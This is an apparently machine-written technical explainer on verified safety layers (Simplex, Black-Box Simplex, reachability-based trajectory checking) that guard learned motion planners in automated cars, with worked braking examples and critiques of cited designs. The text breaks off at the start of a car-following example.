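# Verified safety layers around learned motion planners in automated driving

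## What a safety layer around a learned planner does

A motion planner is the software in an automated car that decides how the car should move over the next few seconds. It takes a description of the road, the other traffic and the route, and returns a plan, which a lower-level controller turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. In much current research the planner is a neural network, and nobody can yet prove that a network of the size these systems use will keep the car out of collisions. Engineers therefore put a smaller mechanism, the safety layer, between the network and the actuators. It checks each plan, lets through those it can show to be safe, and corrects or replaces the rest. The safety layer has to be simple enough for engineers to prove properties of its behavior.

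### What the planner outputs and how it learns

A planner usually outputs a trajectory, which is a list of timed positions and headings. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) uses this format for nuPlan, a benchmark for planners. The benchmark does not require trajectories that a real car could follow, because a tracking controller turns them into motions the vehicle can perform.

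Engineers long wrote planners by hand, typically as a search for the trajectory with the lowest value of some cost function. A learned planner is instead a neural network that outputs a trajectory, a manoeuvre or control commands. An end-to-end driver is a learned planner that works directly from sensor data such as camera images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "end-to-end" more loosely, for any system whose training aims at the final driving task as a whole, and lists outputs that include steering and throttle, waypoints and discrete action tokens. The output format matters more to a safety layer than whether the planner is called end-to-end, because a trajectory shows where the car should be in three seconds, while a steering angle covers only the next instant.

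Training takes two main forms. In imitation learning, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match what expert drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained one driver of each kind. The imitation learner used about 14 hours of human driving, and the reinforcement learner used 10 million simulation steps, equivalent to roughly 12 days of non-stop driving.

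Neither imitation learning nor reinforcement learning rules out any action. An imitator that drifts slightly off the expert's path reaches situations its recordings hardly cover, and its errors compound there. The reward in the CARLA experiment was a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and progress increased it, while collision damage, straying onto the sidewalk and straying into the opposite lane reduced it. Such a reward penalizes collisions but does not forbid them.

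### Why engineers do not verify the network itself

A safety layer would be unnecessary if the planner's network could be proved safe, but generative motion planners, which sample trajectories from a learned distribution, are often too large for verification tools. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports that these tools scale to a few hundred neurons, while the planners often contain millions. The second figure is best read as a count of parameters. A network has many more parameters than neurons, so the gap is a bit narrower than it looks, though still enormous. For comparison, one standard verification test case, a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons, has fewer than 2,000 parameters.

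That network is one of the benchmarks in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), and it illustrates what a proof involves. The verification tool starts from a set of possible positions, speeds and accelerations for the ego vehicle (the automated car itself) and the car in front. It bounds every output the network could give on that set, applies the equations of motion, and obtains a new set that is slightly too large. It repeats this for 50 steps of a tenth of a second and checks that the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the ego vehicle would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The excess can build up from step to step, especially with larger networks, until the set includes collisions that could never happen and the tool can't conclude anything. *Closing the Loop* proposes a solver that certifies the cruise controller in half a second but gets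 no result for a quadrotor whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Verification has also been applied to much bigger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the property to be verified was whether small changes to the pixels of a given image could change its label. This involves a single pass through the network, without a moving car whose motion changes the next image.

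The closest case to real driving is an emergency-braking benchmark by Cai, Fan and Bak, in which a network brakes for a stopped obstacle on a straight road and a second network generates the camera image from the distance. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and in one configuration 3,868 were neither proved safe nor refuted. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, partly with braking arithmetic that doesn't require analyzing the network, but 2,752 remain unresolved even in this simple scenario. Statistical methods scale better, as Nath and colleagues note, but they give weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

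### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for working around an unverifiable component, the Simplex architecture, predates today's learned planners. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s so that factories and defence systems could replace control software without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why the usual safeguard, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. The other computers outvote an improvement installed on a minority of them, and a bug in an upgrade installed on the majority makes the system fail. Simplex keeps a trusted controller in reserve and evaluates the new one by how the machine behaves under its control. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, audience members could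 insert arbitrary bugs into the running control software without degrading the control. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", and explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has verified a slow bubble sort but cannot verify a much faster program. The programmer can still use the fast program if it can only rearrange the items, a quick check confirms that its output is in order, and the bubble sort takes over when the check fails or time runs out. This works because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is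 correct. Sha therefore requires only that the command leave the system in a state the simple controller can still handle.

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, gives an exact rule for when a safety layer should accept a planner's action. The paper's advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module correspond, in a car, to the learned planner, the fallback controller and the checker. Here f(s, a) is the state one time step after taking action a in state s, and β(s) is the action the fallback controller would choose in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback controller never leaves, so if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too. The checker accepts a proposed action a only if f(s, a) is in R; otherwise, the car takes the fallback action β(s). If the car starts in R and the model f is correct,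 then by induction the car stays in R.

In their example, a rover's fallback is to brake at full deceleration a_max. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2·a_max), so R is the set of states in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

The rule does not depend on how the proposed action was produced, so the size of the network does not matter. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, put one such layer around machine-learned, path-tracking and gap-following controllers on a one-tenth-scale race car, without analysing any of the controllers. They compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The guarantee still depends on everything else, above all the model of the car and the forecast of the traffic. Musau and colleagues assume that a rival car holds its speed and direction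 over a short horizon, so their guarantee no longer holds if the rival swerves.

The design also largely assumes that the perceived surroundings are accurate, so a checker cannot protect a pedestrian whom the sensors missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the pairing of a complex and a verifiable component to perception.

### One planning cycle on a two-lane road

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a road with one lane in each direction. A parked van half blocks its lane 60 metres ahead, and a crest hides the oncoming lane beyond the van. The planner produces a new plan every half-second, and the car travels 10 metres in that time. The brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², so a full stop takes 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect.

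The planner proposes a four-second trajectory that swings out past the van and back. The car will execute only the first half-second before the next plan arrives, so the checker takes that part and adds full braking in the car's own lane. The first half-second takes 10 metres and the braking takes 25, for a total of 35. The car has 60 metres available, so the proposal passes. The car drives the first half-second, and the safety layer stores the braking part as a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is a verified trajectory that brings the car to a state it can remain in safely.

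At 50 metres from the van, and again at 40, the same calculation shows that the car can stop in time. The check fails at 30 metres, because the car would hit the van if it continued at this speed for another half-second before braking. Completing the pass would be safe only if no oncoming car could reach that stretch of road first. The checker cannot establish this because the crest blocks the view, so it rejects the proposal. The car falls back on the manoeuvre stored one cycle earlier, brakes at once, and stops 5 metres short of the van.

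An intervention is any cycle, or unbroken run of cycles, in which the car executes something other than the planner's proposal. This one may well have been unnecessary. If the oncoming lane was empty, the layer turned a harmless pass into an emergency stop, which is unpleasant for the passengers and for whoever is driving behind. A layer is permissive if it rejects few safe actions, and much of the engineering effort goes into making layers permissive. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since one could leave the safety controller in charge all the time, as Musau and colleagues point out, following earlier work by Bak and others. A better layer for the van might have a correction rule that changes the plan as little as necessary, for example by slowing the car two cycles earlier and keeping the planner's path.

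The car doesn't have to brake to a standstill either. Once it has slowed to below 10 m/s, the remaining gap is again long enough for half a second at constant speed followed by full braking, so the checker can accept new proposals. A handover is any transfer of control between planner and fallback, in either direction. According to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller in the traditional Simplex design stayed in charge forever once it had taken over, which may suit a plant waiting for a technician but not a car in traffic.

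### Four ways of computing what is safe

The van example uses trajectory checking, which predicts where other road users could be and tests whether the proposed motion and its attached fail-safe manoeuvre stay clear of all those places. Distance rules, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, give formulas for the gaps the ego vehicle must keep and how it must respond when a gap becomes too small. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is non-negative while the car is safe, and the layer admits only commands that keep the number non-negative. A shield is a safety layer that a program computes from a model of the traffic and a set of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen.

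All four mostly concern local safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that earlier filters of this kind deal with collisions, the drivable area and the feasibility of the next manoeuvre, but not with whether the car can still complete its trip.

### Testing the layer in closed loop

In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows a recorded human drive regardless of the planner's output, and the score measures how close the planner's trajectories come to the human's. In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle follows the planner's output, and its resulting position affects the planner's next input. A safety layer's corrections take effect only in the closed loop, so open-loop tests are of little use for judging the layer.

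Open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ widely. In the original nuPlan experiments, an imitation-trained planner scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop, while a simple rule-based car-following planner scored 0.30 and 0.73. These scores are out of date as a ranking of planners. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-driven traffic with learned, more realistic road users and found that the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over.

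Research in this field often uses two simulators, CARLA and nuPlan. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving that renders camera images and accepts steering, throttle and brake commands, so an end-to-end driver can run in it directly. nuPlan is built from 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and mostly gives the planner tracked objects and a map. Other vehicles in nuPlan either replay their recorded paths or react to the ego vehicle. This choice matters for a safety layer because when the layer brakes hard, a replayed car behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive into the ego vehicle, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

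nuPlan's closed-loop score also has a useful feature for anyone who wants to see the price of a layer. It multiplies several factors, so an at-fault collision can bring the score for a scenario to zero, and so can a failure to make progress. A layer that parks the car gains nothing.

### The questions a builder has to answer

With a planner and a simulator in hand, the builder of a safety layer faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

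1. What exactly does the layer guarantee, and under which assumptions about the car, its sensors and other road users?
2. Which computation decides what is safe: trajectories with a fail-safe manoeuvre attached, distance rules, barrier functions and related filters, or a shield?
3. When a proposal fails the check, should the layer replace it, move it to the nearest safe alternative, or remove unsafe options before the planner chooses?
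4. When does the fallback controller take over, and when does it give control back?
5. Should the planner train with the layer in place or without it?
6. How often does the layer intervene, and how many of those interventions were necessary?
7. What do safety layers in production vehicles do, and what evidence would justify trusting one on public roads?

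## Stating the guarantee and the conditions it rests on

A builder who claims that a safety layer works has to state what the car will never do and the conditions that guarantee depends on. The usual argument is a short proof by induction that does not depend on the planner, and most of the difficulty lies in the proof's conditions.

### The safety function and the sets it defines

The state s describes everything relevant to safety at one moment, including the position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle and of the traffic around it. A state is safe if it meets the specification, which usually means that the car is on the road and not colliding with anything. An action a is what the car would execute in one planning cycle, such as the first half-second of a trajectory.

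Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the checker as a safety function φ(s, a). It equals 1 if the checker has verified that a is safe in s, and 0 otherwise. A safe next state is not enough for this. A car doing 20 m/s one metre from a wall is touching nothing, but no action can save it. So φ(s, a) may equal 1 only if two things are true of every state s′ that could follow from a:

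1. s′ is a safe state, and so is every state the car passes through on the way to it.
2. In s′ there is at least one action a′ with φ(s′, a′) = 1.

The verified-safe action set A_φ(s) consists of all actions a for which φ(s, a) = 1. It is usually smaller than the set of actions that are actually safe, because a checker may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. A state s is verified-safe if A_φ(s) is not empty.

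The second requirement makes φ refer to itself, and Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Engineers can compute in advance a set of states within which the car can always remain, so the checker only has to test whether the action leads into this set. Alternatively, the checker can predict the motion some seconds ahead and accept the action if the prediction ends in an invariably safe state, one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The usual example is standing still at the roadside.

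### The proof by induction

The proof follows the car through one cycle and shows that the next cycle starts under the same conditions.

1. The car starts in a verified-safe state, so at least one verified-safe action exists.
2. The planner proposes an action a. If φ(s, a) = 1, the car executes it. By the definition of φ, the next state is safe and again offers a verified-safe action.
3. If φ(s, a) = 0, the car executes a verified-safe action that the layer has in reserve. The next state is again safe and again offers a verified-safe action.

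Either way, the car ends the cycle in a verified-safe state, so the same argument applies to every later cycle. Step 3 requires the layer to have the safe action ready to execute, because a proof that one exists is not enough. The layer in the van example therefore stored a braking manoeuvre in every cycle before it needed one.

The rule from the Neural Simplex work is a special case of this one, because its recoverable region was defined for one particular fallback controller, whereas here any verified-safe action is sufficient.

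### Why the size of the network does not matter

Steps 2 and 3 cover every proposal the planner could make, because each proposal either passes the check or fails it. A manufacturer could therefore retrain the network, or replace it with one of any size, without redoing the proof. A worse planner would make the layer intervene more often but would not affect the guarantee.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, uses a theorem prover to verify a version of this argument for drones. Their general rule treats the untrusted controller as a black box. For a particular drone, an engineer still has to prove that the system starts safe, that it is safe and recoverable whenever the monitor triggers a handover, and that the fallback keeps it safe from there.

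The monitor designed by Slagel and colleagues checks the system only at intervals. Their proof assumes nothing about the network, which is treated as a black box and can do anything the drone is physically capable of between checks. The proof therefore needs limits on the drone. In one example, where one drone follows another, they assume a highest and a lowest speed for both. They could complete the proof only after limiting the interval between checks to the time the follower needs to brake from the highest speed to the lowest.

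### Six conditions and how each can fail

In the earlier example, a car approaches a parked van at 20 m/s, starts to brake 30 metres away and stops 5 metres short. Any one of six failures could cause a crash or hide one that is about to happen.

The check must be sound, meaning it never accepts an unsafe action. A checker that compares positions only every half-second is unsound. At 72 km/h, the car covers 10 metres between comparisons, so its planned path could pass through a crossing cyclist without the two overlapping at either instant. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, avoid this by predicting where traffic could be during whole time intervals.

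The fallback has to be available and work as modelled. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 8. The car would then need 50 metres to stop and would hit the van at about 13 m/s. Braking can also be the wrong fallback, for instance when it leaves the car standing in the middle of a junction.

The car has to start in a verified-safe state. If someone switches the system on when the car is 20 metres from the van and travelling at 20 m/s, A_φ(s) is already empty. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 9 m/s, but no safety layer could prevent the collision.

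If the check delays braking by more than a quarter of a second, the car uses up the 5 metres of margin. The layer therefore needs a deadline for the check. If the check hasn't finished by then, the layer executes the stored manoeuvre.

The state estimate has to be correct to within a known error. Suppose the sensors place the van 6 metres farther away than it is. At a true distance of 30 metres, the checker uses 36. That is just enough for another half-second at constant speed followed by a full stop, so the checker accepts the plan. After that half-second, the car needs 25 metres to stop but has only 20. Engineers can allow for a known error by subtracting it from every estimated distance.

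Finally, the traffic model has to cover what other road users do. If the checker treats a van as parked and the van starts to reverse, the proof no longer applies. Wang and Althoff's method predicts every movement that the traffic rules allow, and drops an assumption about a vehicle once it detects a violation. If no safe trajectory remains, they suggest using an emergency planner to limit the damage.

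Meeting the conditions exactly can be hard even in a simulator. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Lin, Mitsch and colleagues put a monitor, which they had proved correct offline, around a neural network that steers a simulated race car. Satisfying the monitor guarantees that the car can still reach its next waypoint at a suitable speed, provided that the car moves as the model allows. But disturbances made it difficult for the car to satisfy the monitor all the time.

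The network therefore keeps control when this long-term check fails, as long as a second check finds no collision within a short horizon. This reduces interventions but weakens the proof, because a car can be free of collisions up to the end of the horizon and then be unable to avoid one. The recovery procedure depends on the assumption that the car can still reach a state that satisfies both checks.

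### What the layer promises

No safety layer can guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, since another driver can hit it while it is stopped at a red light. According to Krasowski and colleagues, builders therefore often weaken the specification to legal safety or passive safety. Legal safety means that the car has no collisions as long as other road users obey the traffic rules, and passive safety means that the car is at rest if a collision happens. Both are forms of fault-based safety, in which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a failure of the layer.

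This guarantee is reasonable to prove, but it is weaker than it may sound to a passenger. Legal safety guarantees nothing when an oncoming driver crosses the centre line, even if a skilled driver could have swerved out of the way. The guarantee's practical value depends on how often other people break the rules that the traffic model relies on, and the proof contains no information about that.

Nor does the guarantee cover progress or comfort. A car that brakes fully every few seconds satisfies it perfectly.

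### Black-Box Simplex

In the original Simplex design, engineers have to verify the fallback controller in advance, for all the states in which it might take over. That is difficult for a car, whose dynamics are nonlinear and whose surroundings keep changing. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by doing more of the checking on the road. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machines.) Each cycle goes as follows:

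1. The planner proposes a single command.
2. A second controller, which nobody has verified either, extends this command into a sequence that ends somewhere safe. For a car, the sequence might steer to the side of the road and stop.
3. The checker simulates the sequence, or, if the outcome is uncertain, computes all the states it could lead to.
4. If the car would stay safe throughout, and could then repeat the last command forever, the layer stores the new sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
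5. The car executes the next command of the stored sequence.

The layer only replaces one permanently safe sequence with another, so the induction holds no matter what the two controllers produce, even if both are neural networks. If the check runs out of time, the layer aborts it and continues with the old sequence. The layer still needs a verified sequence before the car first moves, an accurate model of the system, and a checker fast enough to examine a whole sequence in every cycle.

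Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of F-16 fighter aircraft with neural-network controllers. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With the safety layer added, 15 aircraft crossed a circle from all sides and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

They also prove that the layer never interferes if three conditions hold: every command from the planner leaves some permanently safe sequence open, the second controller always finds such a sequence if there is one, and the checker accepts every such sequence. Real controllers and checkers will fall short of the last two conditions, at least in dense traffic. So although a builder can prove that a layer is safe, they generally have to measure how permissive it is.

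### Learned drivers without a proof

Many papers describe a learned driver as "safe" without having a proof of this kind. Wang and Althoff list 29 earlier works on safe reinforcement learning for automated vehicles, together with the guarantee each one offers. Their entries fall into these groups:

| Guarantee | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Safe for unlimited time | 4 |
| Safe up to the end of the planning horizon | 4 |
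| Safe for one time step | 2 |
| Safe if the model is accurate, or for a linearized model | 2 |
| Safe with a certain probability | 3 |
| None | 14 |

Of the 14 works without a guarantee, six address safety only through the training objective, for example as a penalty in the reward. Most of the other eight check or correct actions, but in ways that break one of the six conditions. One assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity, and another assumes that braking is always safe at an intersection. A third uses a neural network to predict collisions, so its check is no easier to verify than the planner.

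The six works that guarantee safety for one step or up to the horizon omit the second requirement on φ. Without it, a trajectory can be free of collisions for two seconds and still end at full speed just in front of a wall.

Wang and Althoff made this classification themselves, and it leaves a gap that their own method fills. All four works with an unlimited guarantee let the planner choose only from a short list of actions, while Wang and Althoff's method corrects trajectories from a continuous range. Still, their reasons for the classification are specific enough for a reader to check.

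### When the layer relies on the network's perception

An end-to-end driving network makes the condition on the state estimate much harder to meet. The network works from raw sensor data, but the checker needs a list of objects, and the most convenient source is the network's own object detector. If the network misses a parked truck, it may plan a path through the truck, and the checker will accept the path because the truck is not on its list. The proof is still valid, but the guarantee does not apply because the state estimate is wrong.

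*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the layer its own obstacle detector, which contains no neural network. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. It compares the points where neighbouring beams land and registers an obstacle where the surface suddenly becomes steeper. Because this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an object must be for the detector to be certain to detect it at a given distance.

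From that they derive a maximum safe speed:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the worst-case computing delay, and D is the distance within which the layer is certain to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin. The theorem holds for stationary obstacles above a minimum height. When the vehicle is travelling below v_max, the layer prevents every collision with such an obstacle that the network has missed.

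In their simulation, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds, which gave a speed of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. These values imply that D was only about 21 metres, although the scanner had a range of 100 metres. By their rule of thumb, the scanner's range shrinks to a tenth in haze and to a hundredth in dense fog.

The value for L looks too low. Bansal and colleagues measured worst-case delays of 38 milliseconds for the layer's detector and 10 milliseconds for the rest of the layer. Setting L to the total of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s. Their measurements exclude the wait for new sensor data. If a new scan arrived only every half-second, the limit would drop to about 14 m/s.

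The tests support the theorem within its limits. In 2,400 simulated runs, the car approached a stationary vehicle at different speeds and from different distances. At speeds below the theorem's limit, a car with the safety layer and a network that missed the vehicle did as well as an idealized car that braked from the first moment.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed all of them to inaccurate labels or to detections split into two boxes. This result is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if a second group had also inspected the 163 cases.

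This layer brakes only for obstacles that the network has not detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network fails to detect the deer, the layer brakes. Once the network has detected it, the layer no longer intervenes, even if the planned motion hits the deer. They reason that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and that the layer cannot evaluate this choice. A builder who does not trust the planner therefore also needs a checker for the planned motion.

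### Letting the layer use the network's lane detection

The design causes unnecessary braking, for instance for a parked vehicle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two connections between the network and the safety layer to reduce this braking.

When a proposal fails the check, the layer sends the violated constraints, such as the position of an obstacle, back to the planner and requests a new proposal. This does not reduce safety, because the new proposal has to pass the same check and the fallback remains available. With this feedback, 29 of 39 runs in nuPlan reached the end of the route, although the network had missed an obstacle in its lane. The paper reports no figure for the same runs without the feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

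The other connection, from the network to the layer, is more contentious. The layer still detects obstacles with its own lidar method, but uses the network's lane boundaries to decide how to react. It brakes for an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane, releases the throttle without braking for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

The researchers tested this connection in CARLA with stationary obstacles, no other traffic, daylight and clear weather, using ten runs per setting. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected network crashed every time, while both versions of the layer stopped the car every time. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the older layer completed the route in only 1 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 for the version with lane information. The unprotected network completed all ten, taking about 10.5 seconds,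 compared with about 15 for the layered versions.

A difference between one and seven is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two connections never ran together in one system, and ten runs of one kind of staged scene provide little evidence about ordinary traffic.

*Synergistic Simplex* also proves that the lane connection preserves the older guarantee. The proof requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. It covers the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. The experiments tested only this case. The researchers simulated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, and they assumed correct lane boundaries throughout.

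Suppose the network misses a parked truck and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the truck appears to be in the next lane. The lidar detector finds the truck. The older layer brakes, because its decision does not involve lanes. The newer layer only releases the throttle, so the car may well hit the truck.

The same result follows from the paper's formulas. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle leads to an accident if nothing corrects it, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the layer. When both detectors fail, the probability of an accident is f₁ with the older layer and f₁ + (1 − f₁)·f₂·f₃ with the newer one. Whether the increase is marginal, as the paper describes it, depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, the probability rises from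 10% to about 50%.

*Synergistic Simplex* places this double failure outside the guarantee of both designs. That is doubtful for the older design, because Bansal and colleagues' theorem has no condition about lanes. If its conditions hold, the theorem covers a stationary truck that the network has missed, wherever the network places the lanes. The newer design therefore gives up some safety.

How much it gives up depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which is a real concern with the network used. The experiments used TransFuser++, which Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) introduced in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*. A single encoder, the part of the network that turns sensor data into internal features, supplies both lane and obstacle detection. One of its outputs is an overhead map that labels both lane markings and vehicles. Neither detector feeds into the other,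 so they satisfy the formal definition of independence, but a fault in the encoder can corrupt both.

For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* prohibits the layer from using anything upstream of the obstacle detector. The encoder's faults can reach the layer indirectly, through the lane boundaries.

If each detector failed in one cycle in a thousand, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together in one cycle in a million. If half of each detector's failures came from the shared encoder and affected both, they would fail together in about one cycle in two thousand. But outputs that share features do not always fail together. Jaeger and colleagues show a night scene in which an earlier version of the network planned a path into the opposing lane while its map of the road remained quite accurate. Neither paper measures how often lane and obstacle detection fail at the same time.

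A builder who wants fewer needless stops could take the lane boundaries from a source independent of the obstacle detector, such as a stored map with separate positioning. Lane errors could still make the layer's checks wrong, but they would no longer tend to occur when the network misses an obstacle.

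## Checking each trajectory with a fail-safe manoeuvre attached

The van example had only one parked obstacle. In moving traffic, the checker must also compute where other road users could be by the time the car reaches each point on its trajectory. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tried this on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. They counted a plan as safe if the space the car might occupy never overlapped the space other road users might occupy.

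Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, built a complete safety layer around such a check. Pek (2020) developed the layer in detail in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* and tested it in a BMW. The layer always has another plan ready if it rejects one. Pek points out that many earlier online methods could reject a plan but had no alternative.

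### Predicting where other road users could lawfully be

A car's reachable set at time t contains every state the car could be in at that time:

R(t) = { x(t; x₀, u) : x₀ ∈ X₀ and u(τ) ∈ U for all τ from 0 to t }

Here X₀ is the set of states the car might be in now, given the measurement error, and U is the set of control inputs available to its driver. The car reaches the state x(t; x₀, u) at time t if it starts from x₀ and follows the inputs u. Projecting the set of all these reachable states onto the road gives all the places the car might cover.

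Computing the reachable set exactly for a realistic vehicle takes far too long, so Pek computes an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. Pek models each road user as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit, which allows more than a real car can do. A plan that avoids the larger set also avoids the real one, but the checker will sometimes reject a plan because of a movement that is physically impossible.

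A prediction based only on physics would leave very little road free, since any oncoming car could swerve. The prediction therefore leaves out movements that break traffic rules, so the resulting guarantee is one of legal safety. Pek takes these rules mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The prediction assumes that drivers do not reverse in their lane, leave the road, enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic, or exceed the speed limit by more than a set factor, and that they keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. It also assumes that pedestrians stay within a maximum speed and cross the road roughly at right angles.

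If the engineers forget a rule, the predicted areas are too large and the car drives more cautiously than necessary. It is more dangerous to assume a rule that people break. The checker drops an assumption once a road user violates it, as in Wang and Althoff's method, but this only helps if there is still time to react.

### Ending each plan in an invariably safe state

To keep the car safe beyond the end of the prediction, the layer requires each manoeuvre to end in an invariably safe state. Pek builds the set of all such states, called the invariably safe set, backwards from a state that is plainly safe, such as standing still behind a stopped vehicle. Any state from which the car can reach one already in the set without a collision also belongs to the set.

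This set too is impractical to compute exactly while driving. Here the error has to go the other way, so Pek uses an under-approximation, a smaller set that lies entirely inside the true one. It contains the states in which the car keeps at least one of two distances from the vehicle ahead. The first is enough to brake behind it:

d_brake = v²/(2a) − v_L²/(2a_L) + v·δ

Here v and a are the ego vehicle's speed and braking deceleration, v_L and a_L are those of the leading vehicle, and δ is the delay before the ego vehicle's brakes take effect. The formula assumes that the leader can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. The second distance is enough to swerve into the next lane:

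d_evade = v·t_e − s_L, where t_e = √(2w/a_lat) + δ_s

Here w is the sideways distance to the next lane, a_lat is the lateral acceleration, δ_s is the steering delay, and s_L is the distance the leader covers while braking during t_e. There must also be a safe braking distance in the next lane.

At higher speeds, a car can often still swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. With the values from Pek's track tests, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 13 m/s needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², but only 16 metres to move 3.5 metres sideways at 8 m/s².

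The approximation leaves out little of the true set in the one simulated street where Pek measured the difference. A second calculation gave an outer limit for the true set, and the largest gap between the approximation and that limit was 3.1 metres, at 13.9 m/s. Computing the approximation and checking a trajectory's final state against it took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

### The check in each planning cycle

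A planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead, and by then the predicted areas often cover the whole road. The layer therefore verifies only the first part of the planner's trajectory, together with a fail-safe manoeuvre that branches off it. In Pek's version, each cycle goes as follows:

1. The layer predicts the area that each road user could lawfully occupy at each moment.
2. From these areas it computes the invariably safe set. It then finds the last point on the planner's trajectory at which the car is still in that set.
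3. From this point it plans a braking or evading manoeuvre that stays clear of every predicted area and ends in an invariably safe state.
4. If it finds such a manoeuvre before the deadline, it stores it and releases the planner's trajectory up to the branching point.
5. If it finds none, the car keeps to the trajectory released earlier and, at its branching point, starts the manoeuvre stored with it.

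The stored manoeuvre is still safe when the car needs it because the earlier prediction included everything other road users could lawfully have done since. This is the induction argument from the previous section applied to whole trajectories. While the car follows the manoeuvre, the planner keeps proposing trajectories, and the car switches to the first one that passes the safety check.

Step 3 has to be fast and reliable. Pek plans motion along the lane first, then sideways motion, and formulates each as a convex optimization problem. Every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so the solver can't get stuck on a poor solution. Choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right is not a convex problem, so the layer makes that choice before the optimization.

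A real car also deviates slightly from any planned path, so Pek and colleagues enlarge the area the ego vehicle occupies along its plan to allow for sensor noise, disturbances and the limits of the tracking controller.

The planner can be a neural network, but its trajectories must be physically drivable, which nuPlan, for instance, does not require. An end-to-end driving system that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not fit this design without changes, because it provides neither a trajectory nor the list of objects the safety layer needs.

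### A car-following example

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed, with no free lane beside them. Both cars can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle's brakes respond after 0.3 seconds. The planner produces a new plan every half-second. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the fail-safe manoeuvre always branches off after half a second and that the check takes no time.

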